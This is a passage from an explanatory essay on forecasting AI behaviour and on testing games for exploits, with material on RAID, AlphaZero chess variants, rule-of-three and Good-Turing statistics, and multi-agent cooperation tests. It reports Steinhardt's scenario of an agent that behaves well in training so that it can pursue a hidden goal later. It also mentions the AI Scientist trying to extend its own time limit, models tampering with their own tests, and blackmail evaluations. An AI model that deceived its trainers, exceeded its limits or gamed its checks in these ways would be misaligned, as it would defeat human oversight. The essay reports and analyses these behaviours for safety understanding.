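Some researchers go further and claim that nobody can predict a sufficiently intelligent system. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a short proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict such a system's actions even if they know its goals.

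This is the Deep Blue argument again, with the same limits. The proof requires only one wrong prediction, so a person who correctly predicted 999 of every 1,000 decisions would not contradict it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than guesswork. He also suggests estimating how surprising a system will be from how much more intelligent it is than the person predicting it. The CoastRunners boat was less intelligent than the people who trained it, so by that measure it should not have surprised them, but it did.

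He reports several replies to his position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that if people knew a superintelligence's values, they could predict roughly what world it would bring about. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some outcomes. We can be confident, for instance, that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well people understand the setting in which the system acts. They understand chemistry fairly well but not human psychology, and they keep discovering new ways to manipulate one another.

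The proof alone doesn't support Yampolskiy's inference that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible forever. A designer who can't predict any of a chess program's moves can still be sure that it will stop when its time runs out. To show that no system can be completely safe, Yampolskiy would have to show that every dangerous system can get around every such limit. His more modest conclusion, that developers can still use the predictions they have to make AI safer, is easier to defend.

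The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has argued for combining thought experiments with observation, because trends alone can miss a sudden change. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago from layers of uranium. A pile of 56 layers would do nothing, but with one more layer it would, if left alone, consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. Anyone who had only watched the first 56 layers being added might have expected the 57th to be safe too. Fermi knew where the threshold was because he had a theory of chain reactions and kept taking measurements.

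In one thought experiment, Steinhardt imagines an agent that plans perfectly and has a different goal from the one its designers reward. The agent would behave as they wished during training, so that training would not change its goal, and then pursue that goal once in use. Steinhardt doubts that events will follow this story closely, because it isn't clear why training would produce such a goal and detailed stories about the future are usually wrong. He still took it as a reason to examine how models arrive at their answers, as well as the answers themselves. The story is hard to test because it is so far from existing systems, but it raises a possibility that designers might never discover by observing past behaviour.

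### Does human data help?

Language models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, which is a reason to expect them to be more predictable than agents that start from random play. People are fairly good at guessing what other people will do, and a model that imitates people should often act as they would. It might also have absorbed the unwritten terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had in mind.

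Two of the earlier cases support this. The NetHack agent whose reward came from Llama 2's judgments played more like a sensible person than the agent trained on the score did. The *Minecraft* agent that learned from the opening minutes of people's games did not resort to phantom crafting tables.

But the same NetHack method produced the agent that hallucinated the Oracle. The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit. A human programmer might also think of doing this, but would probably know not to. In the naming game, human behaviour would have been a poor predictor of how many agents it takes to overturn a convention.

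Developers now usually follow the imitation stage with reinforcement learning, particularly for mathematics and programming. Dharna and colleagues argue that starting from internet data has not removed the old failures and can even "supercharge" them. This is plausible because a model that can write code has more ways to interfere with its own test than an agent steering a boat. Their cases show that human data doesn't prevent such failures, but they can't show that the failures have become more frequent. The more a model's final behaviour comes from pursuing a reward, the less its human training data should help predict it.

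### Forecasts since 2025

The best evidence on predictability would come from researchers who wrote down their forecasts before a model was trained or tested, then counted how many came true. Recent work offers mostly individual cases, in which researchers have both overestimated and underestimated what models would do. EleutherAI expected reinforcement learning to bring out cheating in language models more easily than it did. Ajeya Cotra began the Hugging Face investigation expecting far less cooperation among the agents than she found.

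For their 2026 collection, Dharna and colleagues looked for surprises that arose while researchers were working on something else, and mostly left out staged tests, such as those that check whether a model will resort to blackmail. The researchers were generally not looking for the behaviour they found, so the cases are good evidence that experts fail to foresee some of what their systems do, but not of how often this happens.

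Researchers seem to do better when they predict a single, well-defined quantity. De Marzo and his co-authors could estimate how large a group of agents could grow before agreement became impractical, without predicting what any particular agent would say. In the naming game, however, researchers could learn little about which letter a group would choose by testing agents one at a time.

A proper forecasting test would ask many questions of this sort and compare the answers with the results. If a researcher gave 100 predictions a probability of 90% each, about 90 should come true. Even a perfect result would leave out events nobody foresaw, because someone has to think of an event before writing a question about it. A test could cover those events only indirectly, by asking how likely the model is to do something that no other question mentions.

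## How unplanned strategies are looked for before release

Designers can find strategies they didn't think of by testing the game before release. Studios employ people to play it and also run programs that play far more sessions than people could. The strategies these programs find depend a good deal on whether the programs follow a script or learn.

### A wall that wasn't solid

Scripted testing programs often move along a navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces where the designers expect characters to walk. They follow the shortest route on the map. This takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but a program that always walks around a wall never tests whether the wall is solid.

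In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA) compared such a tester with a learning agent. They built a small level for a shooting game and left one wall without a collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops characters from passing through. The learning agent had no map and used a player's controls for walking, turning and jumping. It gained reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away.

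Early in training, the agent wandered over the whole level. By the end it walked straight through the faulty wall, the quickest way to its goals, while the scripted tester went around it. Another level had five places where a character would get stuck. The researchers marked every position where an agent ran out of time, which clearly revealed all five. Navigation meshes rarely cover such places, because designers don't expect players to reach them.

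The system performed about 30,000 game actions a second on five machines, which the researchers equate to 3,000 people playing at once. It produced maps of where the agents had been, and a person had to check them for any path that crossed a wall.

The researchers had planted the faults, so the experiment doesn't show how many the method would find in a finished game. The agent also had a reason to use that hole. If the hole had led away from the goals, the agent would have learned to avoid it, and a few crossings early in training might have been the only sign of the fault. Bergdahl's team recommends using learning agents alongside scripts rather than in place of them. One advantage of the agents is that a studio can retrain them with little extra work after an update, whereas it often has to rewrite scripts.

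### Ten ways past a goalie

A learning agent usually settles on one strategy that works well, so it may find one exploit and miss the rest. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in testing EA's ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Human testers had been looking for ways to fool the game's AI-controlled goalie, and had to repeat the work whenever the developers changed its behaviour.

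The researchers trained 20 agents separately, each from a different random start, to score against the goalie alone. The agents used the same buttons and sticks as a human player, and could act only on every fifth frame so that they would not depend on superhuman reactions. Nine learned the same quick shot from the left of the goal, and the other 11 learned a backhand shot from the right. A developer would have to fix both exploits before finding any others this way.

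The team's method, RAID, instead trains agents one after another and stops rewarding strategies that earlier agents have found. After each agent finishes learning, the program records its average shooting position and most common type of shot over 100 goals. Later agents get no reward for scoring with that type of shot from within two metres of that position. RAID found both of the original patterns and eight more. A run of ten agents took 14 hours on one computer.

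In a longer run of 30 agents, 19 found a strategy that met the researchers' minimum scoring rate of 10%, but only three of the last 11 did. Later agents may have succeeded less often because few good strategies remained, or only because the remaining ones were hard for this kind of agent to learn.

The two-metre rule can also fail to exclude the shots it is meant to exclude. If an agent shoots equally often from two places six metres apart, its average position is three metres from both, so the rule excludes neither and the next agent can learn the same shots again. A milder version of this happened in the experiment, where about a third of one agent's shots fell outside the excluded circle. Other agents scored without shooting. The program recorded strategies only when a player took a shot, so it missed these until the researchers corrected it.

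### Which finds are exploits

When the researchers showed the results of their first run to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers already knew about. The agents could still use these exploits because they were playing an outdated version. The matches are good evidence that RAID finds exploits that matter to a studio. But the paper doesn't report how many exploits the testers had found in total, so we can't calculate what share RAID missed.

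RAID lists effective ways to score, but scoring is the purpose of hockey, so not every strategy on the list is a fault. A forward who draws the goalie to one side and shoots into the other is playing well. If the forward scores just as often because the goalie fails to react to a certain approach, that may be a fault. The reward is the same in both cases, so someone who knows what the designers wanted has to watch the videos and decide. Fuchs and colleagues point out that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them. Once testers have judged a strategy acceptable, they can add it to the list of exclusions, and later agents will look for something else.

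After a repair, a human tester also has to try the old trick by hand to check that it no longer works. If the trick doesn't appear in a new run, the repair may have worked, or the agents may have happened not to find it. In the two RAID runs, which differed only in their random starting points, the agents in each run found a strategy that those in the other missed. Running the old agent against the new goalie isn't a reliable test either, because a small change in the goalie's movements can make the agent fail without removing the weakness.

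### Trying out new rules for chess

Self-play can also show how a rule change would affect a game before anyone adopts it. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, tested nine variants of chess with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing itself. One variant forbids castling, and another lets players capture their own pieces. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for each variant, then had it play 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move.

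The researchers measured balance by White's expected score, the share of games White wins plus half the share of draws. A score of 50% means moving first gives no advantage. They measured the variety of openings by entropy, which is 0 when only one move is worth considering and ln 3 when three moves are equally good. Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it to a number of options. For the first 20 moves of ordinary chess, ten by each side, the entropy was 28.58, equivalent to about 2.6 trillion equally plausible sequences. They also estimated what each piece is worth in pawns by checking how well the difference in pieces predicted the result.

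| Rules | White's score at one minute a move | Plausible openings (trillions) | Value of a rook in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 50.8% | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| No castling | 51.3% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Torpedo (pawns can always move two squares) | 54.0% | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 50.5% | 685 | 3.0 |
| Pawns move only one square | 50.3% | 82,400 | 5.4 |

Torpedo chess gives White the largest advantage of the nine variants. Its faster pawns are also worth more, so a rook is worth fewer of them. The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance, since the standard error of a score over 1,000 games can be as high as 1.6 percentage points, though draws reduce it. Torpedo's larger advantage for White is less likely to be due to chance because it also appeared in the 10,000 faster games, where White scored 56.8%, compared with 51.8% in ordinary chess.

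Some of the counts need interpreting. In the variant where forcing a stalemate wins, 37% of wins came by stalemate. That figure may overstate the rule's importance, because AlphaZero had no reason to prefer checkmate and often chose stalemate when it could have had either. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who studied the games for the project, concluded that the rule would have little effect at a high level. He also judged whether the positions were interesting, which the researchers didn't think numbers could fully capture.

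People might not get the same results. The researchers call their figures a preliminary guess at human play, which assumes that positions hard for AlphaZero are also hard for people. The tests also wouldn't reveal a weakness that both sides share, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones.

### What a clean record proves

A studio that finds nothing still has to decide when to stop testing. Suppose each session independently has the same probability *p* of revealing a certain failure. The probability of *n* sessions without it is

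(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*),

which falls to 5% when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. After *n* clean sessions, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 500 sessions this limit is 0.6%.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, researchers have discussed it since at least 1975, and drug regulators require companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in trials. The rule gives an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower or zero. But the limit can still be too high to be reassuring. If players start a million sessions a day, a rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the studio would need three million clean sessions.

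The calculation also counts only failures that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. A game tester who checks only the final score could record 500 sessions without a failure even if the players ran off the battlefield in every one.

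### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three requires a developer to specify which failure they are counting, but another method estimates how often anything new will turn up. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Ecologists now use such methods to estimate how many species remain undiscovered, and Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, applies them to programs that test other programs.

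Suppose testers play 500 sessions, each built around one strategy, and 20 of the strategies appear in only one session. If you set aside one of the 500 sessions at random, there is a 20 in 500 chance, or 4%, that its strategy appears in none of the others. It would then have been new to anyone who had seen only the other 499. The next session should be about as likely to bring something new, so the Good-Turing estimate is

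probability of a new strategy = (strategies seen exactly once) / (number of sessions).

This gives a designer a figure for the "something else" on their list of possibilities. The 4% estimate covers all new strategies, most of which may be harmless, rather than only exploits.

Böhme also gives formulas for deciding whether more testing is worthwhile. If *f*₁ strategies have appeared once and *f*₂ twice, the estimated number not yet seen is *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). With 20 seen once and ten seen twice, the estimate is 400/20 = 20. By his other formulas, another 500 sessions should reveal about 13 of these, after which the chance that the next session reveals a new strategy should be about 1.5%, down from 4%. The studio can compare this gain with the cost of the sessions.

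### When past sessions are a poor guide

Both calculations assume that future sessions resemble past ones and don't influence each other. The hockey experiment shows that the estimates can be badly wrong when these assumptions fail. In the 20 separate training runs, the agents found two patterns and used each many times. No pattern appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new one is 0/20, or zero. That may have been about right for a 21st agent trained the same way, but RAID found eight more strategies in the same game.

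Applying the formula to RAID itself would make no sense. RAID withholds rewards for repeats, so the 19 strategies it found in 30 attempts were all different, and the formula gives 63% however many strategies remain. Böhme discusses this problem for any test program that uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Ecologists have ways of correcting for such searches, and he thinks software testers could develop similar ones, partly by comparing predictions with results as testing goes on.

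An exploit that is rare in testing can become common after release because players share what they find. If an exploit turns up in one session in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that it won't appear in any of 500 test sessions. That might not matter much if it stayed that rare after release. But once someone posts a video, perhaps 30% of players use it, which makes it 3,000 times as common as it was in testing.

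Players also improve, as the NetHack agents did before one found the Oracle exploit, and some train to beat a particular opponent, as KataGo's attackers did. Even if tests with earlier players reveal no unplanned strategies, players who have improved or trained in this way may still find some.

Böhme's estimate covers only attackers who have no more resources than the tester and search no more efficiently. It also covers only failures that the test program can produce and recognise. For example, a program that tests a phone app by pressing buttons will never find a fault that appears only when the battery is low.

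### Checking every history

Formal verification proves that a chosen property holds in every case, instead of testing a sample. If there are few enough cases, a computer can check them all. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an exhaustive check as part of a method for testing groups of AI agents before deployment.

The researchers asked three language models to describe a strategy for a simple repeated game, then to turn the description into a short program. Half the requests were for strategies that served the group, and half were for selfish ones. The programs then played in place of the language models, so a developer could read them beforehand and reject any that looked dangerous. In all, the researchers collected 9,216 programs for three games.

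In each round, a player either cooperates or defects, and learns afterwards only how many others cooperated. With three opponents that number is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Before the first round there is only an empty history, before the second there are four possible histories, and before the third there are 16. Over seven rounds this adds up to

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461.

Willis and colleagues ran every program on all 5,461 histories to compare how cooperative the models were. The same check could prove, for instance, that a program never defects right after everyone else has cooperated. For programs that make random choices, they ran each history 30 times, which gives an estimate instead of a proof.

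The method quickly becomes impractical as games get longer. The full experiment used games of 20 rounds, which have about 367 billion histories even with four players. Engineers can sometimes prove a property by reasoning about the program without checking every case, but a proof that each agent follows its rules would not show that a group of them does well.

### From four agents to sixty-four

Willis's team therefore also had the programs play together in groups of up to 256. In one game, each player can put one point into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among everyone. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of their point, while the other three gain 1.5 points between them. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back only about 0.03 points. In another game, players share a resource that grows back unless they take too much, similar to the animals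 in *Ultima Online*.

A test with four agents could be badly misleading. In the resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of cooperative and selfish programs. In groups of 64, even when all the programs used its cooperative strategies, the result was only about halfway between the worst and best possible outcomes.

The researchers then simulated 512 people who each choose a model and tell it to be cooperative or selfish, and who tend to copy whoever is earning more. On the same scale, groups of four ended up between 57% and 91%, depending on the game, and groups of 64 ended up between 4% and 23%. The researchers think cooperation survived in some small groups because a few happened to contain only cooperative agents and earned more, so others copied them. If half of all agents are cooperative, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of being entirely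 cooperative, while a group of 64 has practically no chance.

Willis and colleagues present these results as signs of risk, not forecasts. Their agents could not talk, recognise one another or revise their programs during a game. They also had only two actions, so the test could reveal bad combinations of known behaviour but not a new kind of action. OpenAI's agents surprised people by setting up a way to exchange messages, which a two-action game could not have revealed.

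*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a more realistic test, in which developers assemble all the agents and software they intend to use, configured as they will be in use, and let them interact for many rounds in a closed environment. This takes more work than questioning each agent separately, but it can reveal failures that take time to develop and spread.

### Releasing in stages

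A closed environment still differs from the real one, so developers often release a system to a few people first. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to begin with simulations and move gradually to settings where a failure could do more harm. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including records of how the system behaves in use and deliberate attempts to break it, because no single test is reliable enough.

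Suppose a game has an exploit that players find about once in every 100,000 hours of play. If a studio lets 10,000 people play for 20 hours each before release, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of them will find it, and the exploit can affect only those 10,000 people before the studio steps in. The studio still has to notice it, and a player who expects to profit from the exploit may keep quiet until the full release.

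A small release also misses problems that depend on the number of players. In the earlier hunting example, the herd survived 20 hunters but not 30. A studio that added hunters a few at a time and waited after each increase would at least see the herd shrinking. Doubling the number from 20 to 40 would pass the danger point in a single step.

### When repairs cause new problems

A repair changes the game, so it can open a new exploit. The organisers of *Trillion Credit Squadron* closed several loopholes after EURISKO's first victory, and in Lenat's opinion opened more than they closed. Suppose a studio knows of ten exploits, and each repair creates *b* new ones on average. Repairing those creates more in turn, so the expected total number of repairs is

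10 × (1 + *b* + *b*² + …) = 10/(1 − *b*), if *b* is less than 1.

A studio that starts with ten exploits needs 12.5 repairs on average if one repair in five opens a new exploit, and 50 if four in five do. If every repair opens a new one, the repairs never end. Running a 14-hour search like RAID's after every repair would take 175 hours in the first case and 700 in the second, not counting the time needed to watch the results. Studios can save time by testing several repairs together, but then it is harder to tell which one caused a new problem.

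A studio may reasonably leave a minor exploit alone, especially if the code around it affects much of the game. Even a good repair reaches only the people who install it. Some players of *Street Fighter III* and *Super Mario 64* preferred the unrepaired versions, and a developer who has let people download an AI model can't make them replace their copies.
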